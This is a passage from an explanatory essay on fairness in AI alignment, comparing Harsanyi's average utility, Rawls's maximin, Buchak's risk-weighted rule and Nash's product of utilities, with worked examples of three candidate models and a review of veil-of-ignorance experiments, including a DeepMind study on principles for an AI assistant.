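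The same point supports Harsanyi's defence of vNM utilities. Rawls had objected that these numbers reflect attitudes to gambling, which have no moral importance. Harsanyi replied that they show how much people care about things. In his view, someone who pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000 does so because they want $1,000 very badly and hardly mind losing $5. Someone who would take large financial risks to go to university cares a great deal about going, and a theory of justice should take that into account. Sen's objection still applies, since the ticket buyer may simply enjoy gambling.

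The charge of double counting succeeds only against someone who starts with vNM utilities, which Rawls did not. His parties compare primary goods, and he gave the gains and losses in his illustration of maximin in dollars to make this clear. Being cautious with dollar amounts is not redundant, because they don't already reflect attitudes to risk. A person might also be more cautious about who they will be than about what will happen to them once they know who they are, as Grant and his colleagues allowed. Before adding caution to a set of scores, a developer should therefore find out whether the scores already include it.

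### Rules between the average and the minimum

The philosopher Lara Buchak separates caution from utility altogether. Weithman explains the rule, *risk-weighted expected utility*, by starting from the worst outcome, which the chooser is sure to get at least. We then add each possible improvement on it, multiplied by a weight that depends on the chance of doing at least that well. With two possible outcomes,

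value = lower score + r(p) × (higher score − lower score)

where p is the chance of the higher score and the function r expresses the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) is 0 for every chance short of certainty, it is the maximin rule. One of Buchak's examples of a cautious attitude lies between these: r(p) = p².

With groups of equal size, the chance of being in the better-served group is ½, and its square is ¼:

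- **X:** 1 + ¼ × 9 = 3.25
- **Y:** 3 + ¼ × 3 = 3.75
- **Z:** 4

Every group's score still counts, but the lower score in effect gets three quarters of the weight and the higher score one quarter, so Z wins. The result depends on how much weight an even chance of something better gets relative to a certainty. X wins if that weight is more than a third, and Z wins if it is less. At exactly a third, all three candidates score 4. Y never wins outright under this rule, though it does win under some moderate versions of the caution that Grant and his colleagues describe.

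Buchak thinks that when we decide for other people without knowing how they feel about risk, we should use the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable, so the parties may not simply use their own. This answers Pattanaik's objection that attitudes to risk are a matter of taste, but it leaves open how much caution is reasonable. The rule also resembles Rawls's idea that the parties are trustees. The resulting principle gives more weight to people who are worse off but ignores no one, so it would not sacrifice a huge gain for most people to prevent a tiny loss to a few.

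Buchak's rule breaks the independence axiom. With r(p) = p², a 50% chance of 10, or else nothing, is worth 2.5, the same as a certain 2.5. Under that axiom, a coin toss between these two options should also be worth 2.5. But the toss gives a 75% chance of at least 2.5 and a 25% chance of 10, so its value is 0.5625 × 2.5 + 0.0625 × 7.5, or about 1.9. Harsanyi would have called this irrational. Buchak's defenders can reply that the spread of possible results matters to a cautious person, and that the toss has a different spread from either option.

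Weithman objects to a different part of the theory, the information it requires the parties to have. Buchak adopts Harsanyi's assumption of equal chances, and to apply it to Rawls's question, the parties need to know how many people would belong to each social class under each principle. These numbers can change which principle they choose. With r(p) = p², X beats Z once group 1 makes up more than about 58% of the population. Weithman thinks it implausible that the parties could know the numbers for some of the principles they must compare. Buchak has argued that they may use this information if it exists, because someone who knows the size of each class still does not know which class they are in. Weithman replies that the fundamental principles of a society should reflect moral ideals that go beyond impartiality, and that these ideals rule out using the information.

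The practical half of this objection is about choosing principles for a whole society, where the choice itself changes the class structure. It is weaker when someone already knows how large the groups are. Weithman allows that Buchak's rule may be right for other questions of distribution.

Another kind of caution is *ambiguity aversion*, a preference for known chances over unknown ones, as in choosing the urn with 51 red balls. Chung (2022), in *When utilitarianism dominates justice as fairness*, reports the philosopher H. Orri Stefánsson's argument that parties with this preference would choose a view that Stefánsson calls distribution-sensitive utilitarianism and regards as a form of egalitarianism. Unknown chances can favour equality. Suppose, for example, that a party knows only that their chance of being in group 1 is between 25% and 75%, and judges each model by its lowest expected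 score within that range. The values are again 3.25 for X, 3.75 for Y and 4 for Z. Z does best because it gives everyone 4, so its expected score does not depend on the unknown chance. If the range runs from 0% to 100%, the rule becomes maximin. On this account, maximin suits people who know nothing about the odds and are as averse to that ignorance as possible.

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson argues that the parties would reject the difference principle even without probabilities about their identity, because in some cases they could see that adopting it was in nobody's interest. The earlier choice between a certain (4, 4) and a coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10) shows how this can happen. Both groups prefer the toss, so a party can choose it without any view about which group they are in. But a principle that maximises the lowest score after the toss selects (4, 4). Rawls could resist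 this argument if a score of 0 meant losing a basic liberty, but his reply would then depend on how bad that loss is, not on the missing probabilities.

Using an economic model, Chung argues that when people's productive abilities differ enough, a utilitarian society gives every member higher well-being than a society governed by Rawls's two principles. Everyone behind the veil would then choose utilitarianism, whatever their attitude to risk. This is possible because Rawls's principle maximises the primary goods of the least advantaged, which may not maximise their well-being. If a rule instead maximised the lowest level of well-being, no alternative could make everyone better off, because none could raise that lowest level. Chung's argument therefore counts against Rawls's measure of advantage more than against giving priority to the worst position.

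### Is the dispute about rationality?

The philosopher Michael Moehler argues that the disagreement between Rawls and Harsanyi concerns their moral ideals more than how to apply decision theory. Each designed his version of the original position to model a different ideal, and each gets the principle that fits it. On this view neither wins the dispute, but the dispute does show which moral assumptions each conclusion depends on.

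What both men wrote is good evidence for this. Rawls said openly that he wanted to define the original position so that it would give the desired solution. Harsanyi's best reason for equal chances was that everyone's interests deserve equal weight. Hiding the size of each group from the parties makes sense if they stand for citizens who must be able to justify their institutions to one another, while telling them makes sense if they stand for a sympathetic observer who cares equally about each person. Chung lists other assumptions that affect the result, including the parties' attitude to risk and whether they are distributing welfare, resources or something else, and rationality alone does not settle all of these.

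But Moehler may go too far in concluding that there is no winner. We can still compare moral ideals by looking at what they imply, as Harsanyi did with the education case and Rawls did with the persecuted minority. Some of the arguments also fail on their own terms. Harsanyi did not show that all observers would compute the same average, and Rawls did not show that missing probabilities alone justify maximin.

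De Coninck and Van De Putte (2024), in *Original position arguments*, ask which principles this kind of argument could support. They consider a planner who must choose between policies without knowing the probabilities of different circumstances. Their example has two people, two possible circumstances and three policies. The table shows how well off each person would be under each policy.

| Position | Policy a | Policy b | Policy c |
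|---|---|---|---|
| First person, circumstance 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| First person, circumstance 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Second person, circumstance 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Second person, circumstance 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Someone behind the veil knows neither which person they are nor which circumstance will occur, so each policy has four possible results for them. The results of policy c are 6, 0, 0 and 2, which average 2, compared with 1.5 for a and 1.75 for b. Someone who treats the four results as equally likely therefore chooses c. Someone who follows the maximin rule rejects c, because its worst result is 0, while the worst result under a or b is 1.

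De Coninck and Van De Putte prove that, roughly speaking, an original position argument can support a rule for social choice if and only if the rule ignores who gets what and in which circumstances. Averaging the possible results passes this test, and so does taking the lowest. The theorem therefore does not decide between Harsanyi and Rawls, but it does rule out original position arguments for some other views. In Diamond's case, a government can give an indivisible good to A or toss a coin to decide between A and B. If the good is worth 1, both options offer someone behind the veil the same four possible results: 1, 1, 0 and 0. An original position argument therefore cannot explain why the coin toss is fairer.

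The usual worst-group objective in AI training fails the same test because it takes the minimum of scores that are already averages, and so ranks the coin toss higher. De Coninck and Van De Putte suggest that results like theirs could count against the rules that fail, against Rawls's approach to fairness, or in favour of a richer model of individual choice. A developer who wants to use the veil to defend this objective needs a richer model in which people fear being in a badly served group more than getting a bad answer by chance.

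## The case for multiplying utilities instead of adding them

A developer's reason to choose Y, the model with the highest product, comes from the mathematician John Nash, not from Harsanyi or Rawls. Nash asked how two people who know who they are would share the gains from working together.

### What two bargainers would accept

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) imagined two equally skilled bargainers who know each other's tastes and can do nothing without each other's consent. Each has a vNM utility of zero if they fail to agree. They may also agree to choose between two bargains by tossing a coin.

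In Nash's example, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 points and Jack gains 5. The product of their gains is 60, and no other exchange has a higher product. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and 1 to Jack. If Bill kept it, he would gain 14 and Jack would gain 4, so the total would be higher but the product would fall to 56. Giving up the ball increases the product because it reduces Bill's gain by a seventh and raises Jack's by a quarter.

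Nash derived the product from four conditions on the outcome:

- **Efficiency:** the bargainers do not settle for one bargain if another would be better for both.
- **Symmetry:** if the possible bargains look the same from both sides, the two gain equally.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** taking away bargains they would not have chosen does not change their choice. This differs from the vNM independence axiom, which is about gambles.
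- **Independence of units:** multiplying all of one person's utilities by a positive number changes nothing. Nash did not list this separately, because vNM utilities have no fixed unit.

To prove the result, we rescale both people's utilities so that the bargain with the highest product gives them 1 each. No available bargain can now have a total above 2, because mixing a small chance of such a bargain with (1, 1) would raise the product above 1. We then add imaginary bargains until the set is symmetrical, still with no total above 2. Efficiency and symmetry select (1, 1) from this larger set. Removing the imaginary bargains must not change the choice, so (1, 1) is also the solution to the original problem.

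If groups 1 and 2 bargained over the three candidate models, and would have no model at all if they failed to agree, they would choose Y. Harsanyi showed in *Approaches to the Bargaining Problem Before and After the Theory of Games* (1956) that an older bargaining theory by the economist Frederik Zeuthen gives the same result. In that theory, the side less willing to risk a breakdown makes the next concession. Suppose group 1 demands X and group 2 demands Z. Group 1 is holding out for 10 when it could have 4, so it would accept up to a 60% risk of ending up with nothing. Group 2 is holding out for 4 when it could have 1, so it would accept up to 75%. Group 1 therefore gives way and proposes Y. Group 1 is now holding out for 6 when it could have 4, so it would accept up to a 33% risk. Group 2 is holding out for 4 when it could have 3, so it would accept only up to 25%. Group 2 gives way, and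 they settle on Y.

Harsanyi therefore knew the case for multiplying utilities well. He used the product to explain what self-interested people would agree to, but kept average utility as his theory of what morality requires.

Other reasonable conditions support a different rule. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, dropped the condition about irrelevant alternatives and instead required that nobody should lose when the possible bargains expand in their favour. Under their solution, each side gets the same fraction of the most it could get. Here that means using X one time in six and Y otherwise, which gives the groups 6.67 and 2.67, two thirds of their best possible scores.

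### From a bargain to a ranking

Nash's theory picks out a single bargain, but a developer may want to rank every option. In 1979, the economists Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura took as a baseline an outcome that is among the worst for everyone, and ranked options by the product of each person's utility gain over it. *Multi-User Dueling Bandits* (2026), which uses this product to learn from several users' choices between pairs of options, lists four axioms behind it. The table adds a fifth condition and shows whether the sum and the minimum satisfy each one.

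| Condition | Meaning | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto | Society prefers whatever everyone prefers | Yes | Yes |
| Irrelevant alternatives | The ranking of two options does not depend on people's views of others, except the worst outcome | Yes | Yes |
| Anonymity | It does not matter who gets which score | Yes | Yes |
| Continuity | Tiny changes in scores do not reverse a clear ranking | Yes | Yes |
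| Independence of units | Multiplying one person's gains by a constant changes nothing | No | No |

The four axioms alone do not require the product, since a sum of comparable utilities satisfies them too. The fifth condition, that each person's zero and unit are arbitrary, rules out the sum. *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (Shilov, Nax and Bolognani, 2026) states that an acceptable ranking must then multiply people's gains over a baseline, possibly with weights. Anonymity makes the weights equal.

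By anonymity, scores of (1, 2) are as good as (2, 1). If units are arbitrary, we can multiply group 1's scores by 6 and group 2's by 1.5, so Y's scores of (6, 3) are as good as (12, 1.5). Both groups prefer (12, 1.5) to the (10, 1) they get from X, so Y is better than X. The same method shows that any two outcomes with equal products are equally good.

A utilitarian can accept the first four conditions but, like Harsanyi, will want to keep the comparisons between people that the fifth rules out. Harsanyi would also object that the product of expected utilities violates the vNM independence axiom. A Rawlsian has to reject the fifth condition too, because nobody can identify the worst position without comparing what people have. The lexical difference principle also violates continuity. It ranks (4, 9) above (4, 6), but any increase in the second outcome's 4, however small, reverses the order.

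Someone who wants to add utilities but has no common unit might rescale each group's scores to run from 0 to 1. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that dividing by each person's range makes the ranking depend on irrelevant alternatives. In the running example, this rescaling produces a three-way tie. Adding a useless fourth candidate that scores (4, 0) makes X win, while adding one that scores (0, 1) instead makes Z win. A developer could get either result by choosing which bad candidate to include.

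So the product is a good answer when we can't compare one person's gains with another's. But the running example assumes that a point means the same to both groups, so the argument about units doesn't support Y in that case.

### The product behind the veil

The product can also be given a place behind the veil. Suppose an observer has an equal chance of being anyone, as Harsanyi proposed, but averages the logarithms of people's utilities:

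W = (1/n) × [log U₁ + log U₂ + … + log U_n] = log [(U₁ × U₂ × … × U_n)^(1/n)]

The right-hand side increases whenever the product does, so the two rank options identically. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) defines the Nash objective in this form and notes that it requires every utility to be above zero.

With groups of equal size, the observer finds X as good as a guaranteed score of 3.2, Y as good as 4.2 and Z as good as 4. Y wins because logarithms, like the product, respond to proportional changes in the scores. For groups of unequal size, *Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) raises each group's score to the power of the group's size before multiplying, which weights the logarithm of the score by that size. Y then wins when group 2 makes up between about 32% and 58% of the population, whereas it never wins outright for Harsanyi's observer.

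The AI researcher Scott Garrabrant makes the fullest case for this reading in his essay series *Geometric Rationality* (2022). He observes that utilitarians and egalitarians both have to choose units for people's utilities, and that the choice can undermine either view. If Cookie Monster gets an enormous number of points per cookie, a utilitarian must give him nearly everything. If Oscar the Grouch hates every possible world and can gain only a tiny fraction of a point, an egalitarian must devote nearly everything to him.

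Garrabrant's solution is to look for units on which the two views agree. If we know where zero is, can randomise between options and can give everyone a positive score, such units always exist, and both views then choose the outcome with the highest product. In the running example, dividing group 1's scores by 6 and group 2's by 3 turns X into (1.67, 0.33), Y into (1, 1) and Z into (0.67, 1.33). All three now total 2, so a utilitarian has no objection to Y, and maximin favours Y because it has the highest minimum. Nash's proof uses the same rescaling.

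This agreement is elegant but less impressive than it looks, because we choose the units after finding the highest product. If a point already means the same to both groups, the rescaling counts each of group 2's points as two of group 1's, and a utilitarian has good reason to object to that.

Someone cautious about who they will be could use a square root or a reciprocal instead of a logarithm. The best reason to choose the logarithm is that changing the units of one person's utility doesn't change the ranking of options, because multiplying that utility by a constant adds the same amount to its logarithm under every option. Among the cautious formulas in Arrow's family, only the logarithm keeps the ranking fixed in this way. This is a reason to use logarithms when we cannot compare people's lives, but it has no bearing on how much caution is reasonable. If we can compare lives, the logarithm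 is one degree of caution among many, and it needs a separate defence against the charge of counting caution twice.

Multiplying utilities is also cautious in a strange way. The caution has no limit near zero. An observer would rather everyone scored 0.001 than accept a one-in-a-million chance of scoring 0, however well everyone else did, and Harsanyi would find that refusal absurd. Further from zero, multiplying can protect people very little. If ten people double their scores and an eleventh loses 99.9% of theirs, a trade Rawls could hardly accept, the product still goes up, because ten doublings multiply it by 1,024.

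Garrabrant accepts that the product breaks the vNM independence axiom, and defends this with a story about a couple. Alice wants to move to Atlanta, and Bob wants even more strongly to move to Boston, so they would choose Boston. Bob then gets an 80% chance of a job in California, which he would love. They agree to move there if he gets it and to Atlanta if he doesn't, because he has already had a good chance of getting what he wants. This violates the axiom, under which the possibility of California should not affect the choice between Atlanta and Boston. If Bob could compensate Alice for moving to Boston, both might prefer that, but Garrabrant assumes he cannot. The couple's plan seems fair, but like Epstein and Segal's remedy, it makes the best choice today depend on something that did not happen.

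### When people can walk away

*Unpacking Geometric Rationality*, a later essay on Garrabrant's ideas, asks what the veil has to do with an agent that already knows who it is. Nash's argument does not need a veil. His bargainers know their own positions and can refuse a deal, so a good fallback helps whoever has one.

Suppose members of group 1 could get a score of 5 from a rival company's chatbot, while group 2 has no alternative. Measured as gains over these fallbacks, X gives (5, 1), with a product of 5, and Y gives (1, 3), with a product of 3. Z would leave group 1 worse off than its fallback. X is therefore chosen, even though the three models are unchanged. If group 2 had a fallback of 2 and group 1 had none, group 2 would refuse X, and Z would be chosen over Y because its product is 8 and Y's is 6.

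Fear of ending up with nothing also weakens a bargainer. If two people are dividing $100 and both value money in proportion to the amount, Nash's solution gives them $50 each. If one is more cautious, with a utility equal to the square root of their money, that person gets only about $33. In Rawls's argument, by contrast, caution leads the parties to protect the worst position.

Rawls rejected bargaining as a basis for justice for this sort of reason. He discussed the philosopher Richard Braithwaite's example of a pianist and a trumpeter who live in neighbouring flats. The pianist hates it when both play at once and the trumpeter minds much less, so the trumpeter has the stronger threat and gets more of the evenings. Rawls held that dividing things according to people's power to threaten each other is not a conception of justice, and his veil of ignorance takes that power away.

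Two later theorists tried to keep the bargaining and deal with the threats, but neither ended up recommending the product. The philosopher David Gauthier argued in 1986 that people should bargain knowing who they are, but from a fallback that leaves out whatever they gained by making others worse off. With two people, his bargaining rule gives the same result as Kalai and Smorodinsky's. The economist Ken Binmore put the bargaining behind a veil and kept the existing state of affairs as the fallback, arguing that people will not stick to a social contract if they can do better by leaving it. He concluded that the bargain would be utilitarian if an outside power could enforce it, and egalitarian if, as he believed, none could.

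### Where zero should be for an AI model

Some problems have an obvious zero. Hall and colleagues describe a grid operator that has to limit how much solar power each household feeds into the network. A household's zero is selling nothing, and maximising the product of the amounts sold never shuts a household out completely. The users of an AI model do not bargain with one another, so the developer has to decide what counts as their zero. The table compares three possibilities using invented figures.

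| Zero point | Score at zero (groups 1, 2) | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0, 0 | 10 | **18** | 16 |
| Reference model | 1, 2 | ruled out | 5 | **6** |
| Worst available output | 0, −6 | **70** | 54 | 40 |

Measuring from the *reference model* favours whichever group that model already serves well. Here the model gives group 2 a score of 2, so X would leave that group worse off, and Z wins. If the model had served group 1 well, with scores of 5 and 0, X would win, as it did when group 1 had a rival chatbot. This baseline is attractive because the developer can run the reference model and promise that preference training will not lower any group's score. But users cannot normally fall back on a model they have never been offered, and its scores may only reflect whose writing was most common in its training text. It is hard to see why a group should be entitled to keep that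 advantage.

*No model at all* is closer to Nash's idea of failing to cooperate. A less obvious drawback is that it gives the most weight to those who gain least. Suppose a medical chatbot is worth 2 points to someone with a good doctor and 10 to someone with none. The product counts a small improvement for the first person five times as heavily as an equal improvement for the second, who may need it more. The product also stops giving a sensible ranking when some people would prefer that nobody used the chatbot, because they score below zero under every candidate.

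Setting zero at the *worst available output* avoids negative scores, but it can penalise the group most exposed to harm. In the table, that output leaves group 1 unaffected and lowers group 2's score by six points. Measured from there, even X looks like a large gain for group 2, so losing a couple of points seems to matter little and X wins. Zhong and colleagues add a constant to every reward, which puts zero lower still. The lower zero is for everyone, the more the product behaves like a sum.

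The worst outcome may also depend on which options are on the list. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that puts AI models in strategic situations, measures each player's gain from their lowest payoff in the game. Among X, Y and Z, this makes Y the winner, because X and Z each give one group its lowest score and so have a product of zero. Adding a bad candidate that scores (4, −5) changes the products to 36 for X, 16 for Y and 0 for Z, so X wins instead. In the benchmark's own scenarios, however, the sum, the product and the minimum select the same outcomes 90% of the time.

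Of the three possible zero points, the outcome with no model seems the best to start with, because utilities then measure what the developer's decision does for people. A developer who uses it should still check whether a different zero would change the winner, and be ready to defend the choice of zero on moral grounds.

One recent training method avoids the problem by constructing both of the scores it multiplies. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *GTALIGN*, trained a small language model to treat a conversation as a game between itself and the user. Its reward is

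√(user welfare × model welfare)

User welfare combines the quality of the answer with how quickly someone can read it. Model welfare combines quality, length, and how well the model follows a set format for reasoning about the game. In a user study, the method raised satisfaction ratings by 11.3%. The method balances the user against goals the designers set for the model, but does not balance groups of users who disagree.

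Zhu and colleagues justify the product with three conditions: the rule should treat both sides alike, give a higher score when either side gains, and give a score of zero when either side gets nothing. The harmonic mean, 2UL/(U + L), also meets these conditions, and it ranks Y and Z equally in the running example. The training prompt also doesn't use the product. It instructs the model to choose the reply with the highest *total* payoff, and it allows negative payoffs. With negative payoffs, multiplying can rank losses above gains, since two losses of 5 have a product of 25 and two gains of 4 have a product of 16.

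## What people choose in veil-of-ignorance experiments

Harsanyi and Rawls argued about what someone behind a veil of ignorance would choose, but neither ran experiments to find out. Since the 1980s, researchers have tested this on real people, usually by having them pick a rule for sharing money or help before they learn which share will be theirs. Participants cannot forget their own sex or religion, so these veils mostly hide their future position in the experiment.

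### An average with a floor

In the best-known early experiments, the political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer asked groups to discuss four principles for distributing income and agree on one before anyone knew which income they would get. The principles were to maximise the lowest income, maximise the average, maximise the average while guaranteeing everyone a minimum, and maximise the average while limiting the gap between top and bottom. Most groups chose the average with a guaranteed minimum, as Paulo and Pölzler recount in *X-Phi and Impartiality Thought Experiments* (2020). No group chose to maximise the lowest income, the option closest to Rawls's difference principle. Later experiments, including some in Korea and Poland, produced similar results.

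The principle that groups chose most often closely resembles restricted utility, which Rawls rejected in his second comparison. Once everyone was guaranteed a minimum, most groups were willing to accept risk above it.

Paulo and Pölzler doubt that these experiments bear much on Rawls's theory. Participants knew everything about themselves except their income class, and income stood in for every other primary good, including the social bases of self-respect. They also said which principle they preferred, whereas Rawls asked what rational representatives of free and equal citizens would agree to. The worst outcome in an experiment was earning a little less that day, and it's reasonable to take more risk with a day's earnings than with one's prospects for a whole life.

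### Fear for oneself or concern for others

Behind a veil of ignorance, inequality is also a personal risk. *Biases in choices about fairness* gives the example of a society in which 2% of people live in poverty. Anyone who does not know their place in it has a 2% chance of being poor. People who choose a more equal society may therefore be protecting themselves, or they may care about whoever ends up poor.

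The economist Hannah Schildberg-Hörisch tried to separate these motives by comparing choices that affected other people with choices that affected only the chooser. If participants had cared only about their own risk, they should have chosen the same way in both cases. Instead, they gave more priority to the worst-off position when other people were involved, according to *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023).

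People's choices still seem to depend on their attitudes to risk. In *Rawlsian maximin rule operates as a common cognitive anchor in distributive justice* (2016), Kameda, Inukai and colleagues had people divide rewards among others and, in a separate task, choose gambles for themselves. People who gave priority to the worst-off person when dividing rewards tended to avoid risky gambles, while those who favoured the largest total preferred riskier gambles that paid more on average. This somewhat supports Pattanaik's objection that Harsanyi's observers may disagree because they have different tastes for risk.

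Kameda and colleagues also tracked what people paid attention to. According to a talk abstract from Keio University, both kinds of participant attended most to the worst possible outcome, and did so within about half a second of seeing the options. This doesn't mean they all gave it priority. Kappes, Kahane and Crockett (2016) point out in *From risk to fairness* that participants who favoured the largest total also noticed the worst-off person but used the information differently. They add that the options in these experiments did not differ much in total welfare. We therefore can't tell from the results how many people would choose (4, 4) over (100, 3.9), as strict maximin requires.

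Two related experiments without a veil also put people in the position of an outsider. *Reducing variance or helping the poorest* (Ueshima and Kameda, 2021) found that participants rejected the option with the largest total payoff 73.2% of the time. Concern for the lowest payoff explained their choices better than a general dislike of unequal payoffs. In *Decomposing the neurocomputational mechanisms of deontological moral preferences* (2026), participants decided whether a harm, measured in seconds, should fall on one person or on a group. Choosing the group caused more total harm but spared one person an especially large share. Participants chose the group 59% of the time.

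People seem less willing to protect the worst position when doing so reduces total income. In *Human pursuance of equality hinges on mental processes*, Takesue, Miyauchi and colleagues (2017) asked participants in Japan to vote on incomes in an imaginary society with three income classes of equal size. Participants could leave incomes alone, make them somewhat more equal or make them fully equal, but a quarter of any money transferred was lost. Full equality was best for the lowest class, which makes it the maximin choice, but participants behind the veil chose it in only 27.7% of trials.

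The design favoured maximising the average, so this result is weaker evidence against maximin than it looks. The experimenters reassigned the classes at random in every round, so someone who was poor in one round could easily be rich in the next, and they paid participants according to their total earnings. These are close to the conditions under which Edgeworth's argument for utility works. Rawls replied that real societies do not meet those conditions.

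### When the veil favours the greater number

*Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) reports seven experiments with 6,261 participants. In one, described in Suttie's *How to trick your mind into making fair decisions* (2019), a hospital can save nine earthquake victims by taking one patient off oxygen. Half of the participants first reasoned behind the veil, imagining that they had a one-in-ten chance of being the patient and a nine-in-ten chance of being one of the victims. Everyone then said what they would do if they were in charge. Those who had first imagined these odds were more willing to take the patient off oxygen and more likely to think it morally right.

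In another experiment, which used real money, American participants could direct $200 to a charity that would cure one American of blindness or to one that would cure two people in India. Participants in the veil group learned that they had a one-in-three chance of being the American and a two-in-three chance of being one of the Indians (Marketplace, *Want to be fair try ignorance*, 2020). They were more likely to choose the Indian charity.

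Huang and colleagues tested whether arithmetic or imagining other people's positions was enough to produce this effect. In a dilemma about a self-driving car that must kill either its one passenger or nine pedestrians, they gave some participants reversed odds, with a nine-in-ten chance of being the passenger. These participants had to imagine and calculate just as much, but they were later less likely to favour saving the pedestrians. The effect therefore seems to depend on giving each person equal consideration.

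Greene, Huang and Bazerman, in *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, argue that the findings support consequentialism, the view that we should judge actions by their results. The findings may support it against the view that taking a patient off oxygen is always wrong, but they are much weaker evidence for Harsanyi against Rawls, because everyone in these cases stands to lose the same thing. Somebody dies whatever the hospital does, so the worst position is equally bad either way. As with Harsanyi's two pneumonia patients, the lexical difference principle then requires comparing the next-worst positions, which favours saving the nine, as Harsanyi's observer would.

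Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making*, object to the uneven odds because a participant who is nine times as likely to be a pedestrian can choose to save the pedestrians out of self-interest. They prefer to give participants an even chance of being the passenger or a pedestrian. But Harsanyi meant the choice to be self-interested, and the uneven odds follow from giving participants the same chance of being each person in the accident. Even odds would give the one passenger as much weight as all the pedestrians together.

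Rawls did not want the parties to know any odds. In *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance*, Bruno, Spoto and colleagues (2023) compared a veil that hides people's chances completely with one that gives them limited information, using scenarios about self-driving cars and a sample of 239 Italians. They expected more people to follow maximin under the first veil and more to save the greatest number under the second. The veil did affect people's judgements, but its effect seemed to depend on the order in which they received the information, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect came from ignorance itself.

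### Choosing a principle for an AI assistant

Weidinger and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, applied the veil directly to AI. They recruited 2,508 people in the UK for five online studies and analysed the answers of the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test. Each participant joined a group of four in which the other three players were really computer programs. Each player harvested trees in a separate field, and some fields had many more trees than others. Participants expected a bonus for each tree harvested in their own field.

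Each participant chose the principle that an AI assistant would follow when adding to the harvest. One principle was to collect as many trees as possible, which meant working in the densest fields and helping the players who were already ahead. The other was to collect trees for the "most disadvantaged" players. Some participants knew which field was theirs when they chose, while those behind the veil found out only afterwards.

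The table shows how much the veil raised the odds of choosing to help the worst-placed players.

| Study | Setting | Participants | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Written description of the harvest | 239 | 9.3 |
| 2 | Larger repeat of study 1 | 890 | 2.6 |
| 3 | Live game in which participants moved a figure around a field | 891 | 2.2 |
| 4 | Participants knew the other players were bots | 253 | 4.5 |
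| 5 | Principles labelled only "A" and "B" | 235 | No significant effect |

An odds ratio of 1 means the veil made no difference. If half the people who knew their position chose to help the worst-placed players, a ratio of 2.6 would mean that 72% of those behind the veil did so, and 9.3 would mean 90%. The 9.3 estimate is very uncertain, since the data are compatible with anything from 2.7 to 37.6. The two large studies give a better idea of the size of the effect.

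In study 5, participants still saw charts of how each principle would distribute the trees, but no description in words. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that people need a description to reason morally about the options. The word "disadvantaged" may also have attracted sympathy that a chart did not, or the study may have been too small to detect a moderate effect. Anyone who plans to ask the public about principles for AI should probably test more than one wording.

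### Would people stick to their choice?

After the harvest, Weidinger and colleagues randomly assigned participants new positions and asked which principle they would choose for another round. The most informative answers came from people who had benefited from their original principle but would now do better under the other one. Of these people in study 2, 66% of those who had chosen behind the veil to help the worst-placed players kept that principle, compared with 30% of those who had chosen it knowing their position. Among those who had chosen the largest harvest, only 29% of the veil group and 33% of the other group kept their principle.

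This is some evidence that people can stand by a principle that stops benefiting them, as Rawls's parties must. But many people who knew they had a poor field probably chose to help the worst-placed players because they themselves would benefit, so their switching when they no longer benefited is unsurprising. The extra round was also hypothetical, so nobody gave up real money. In studies 4 and 5, the veil had no significant effect on whether people kept their principle.

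In study 1, attitudes to risk explained 6.5% of the variation in what people chose behind the veil, and political views explained even less. Whether people mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for 51.2%. One participant wrote, "I figured I might as well make it more fair for everyone."

The comparison favours fairness over caution as an explanation, because people explained their choices after making them. Someone who has just chosen to help the worst-placed players has an obvious reason to call that fair, whereas a general questionnaire about risk may miss how cautious someone is in this game. In Study 4, participants knew that the other players were bots, which cannot be treated unfairly in any ordinary sense, yet the veil still made them more likely to help the worst-placed position. They may have been protecting themselves, or acting fairly out of habit even though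 it served no purpose.

The studies gave participants only two principles to choose from, so they could not show that people favour strict maximin. If a developer offered people only models X and Z, someone following maximin would choose Z, but so would someone who wanted every group to score at least 3, someone who multiplied the scores, and someone who was only moderately cautious. Weidinger and colleagues recommend testing principles of equal benefit and principles that combine maximisation with a guaranteed return for the worst-off.

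The studies also left out disagreement about values. Everyone in the game wanted trees, and the players differed only in how many they could get. When people disagree about whether a chatbot should joke about religion, helping one side more may make the answers worse for the other.

### The sum against the product

Moore and colleagues compared the sum with the product by asking American adults, without a veil of ignorance, to judge health policies that affected other people. In each scenario, three groups of equal size faced three proposals, and participants picked the "best compromise". In this example, the figures are the dollars each group would save on an average medical visit.

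| Proposal | Group A | Group B | Group C | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51 | 1 | 1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | 1 | 101 | 101 | **203** | 10,201 |
| Three | 51 | 51 | 51 | 153 | **132,651** |

When the product and the sum favoured different proposals, 54% of answers matched the product and 17% matched the sum. Random guessing would have matched each about 33% of the time. With charts to help participants compare the proposals, 67–76% of answers matched the product and 11–18% matched the sum. Participants favoured the product whether the charts showed the sum as an area or the product as a volume.

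The main scenarios cannot show that people were doing anything like multiplying, because they used only the values 1, 51 and 101. With those values, the sum and the product clearly rank proposals differently only in choices like the one between proposals two and three. Proposal three also has the highest minimum and treats the groups equally, so anyone who disliked leaving a group with $1 would choose it. A second set of scenarios with random values is better evidence, and people favoured the product over the sum there too. Moore and colleagues also found a strong preference for the product over the minimum. But the word "compromise" may have encouraged people to look for a proposal that gave every group something. They might have answered differently if asked which proposal would do the most good.

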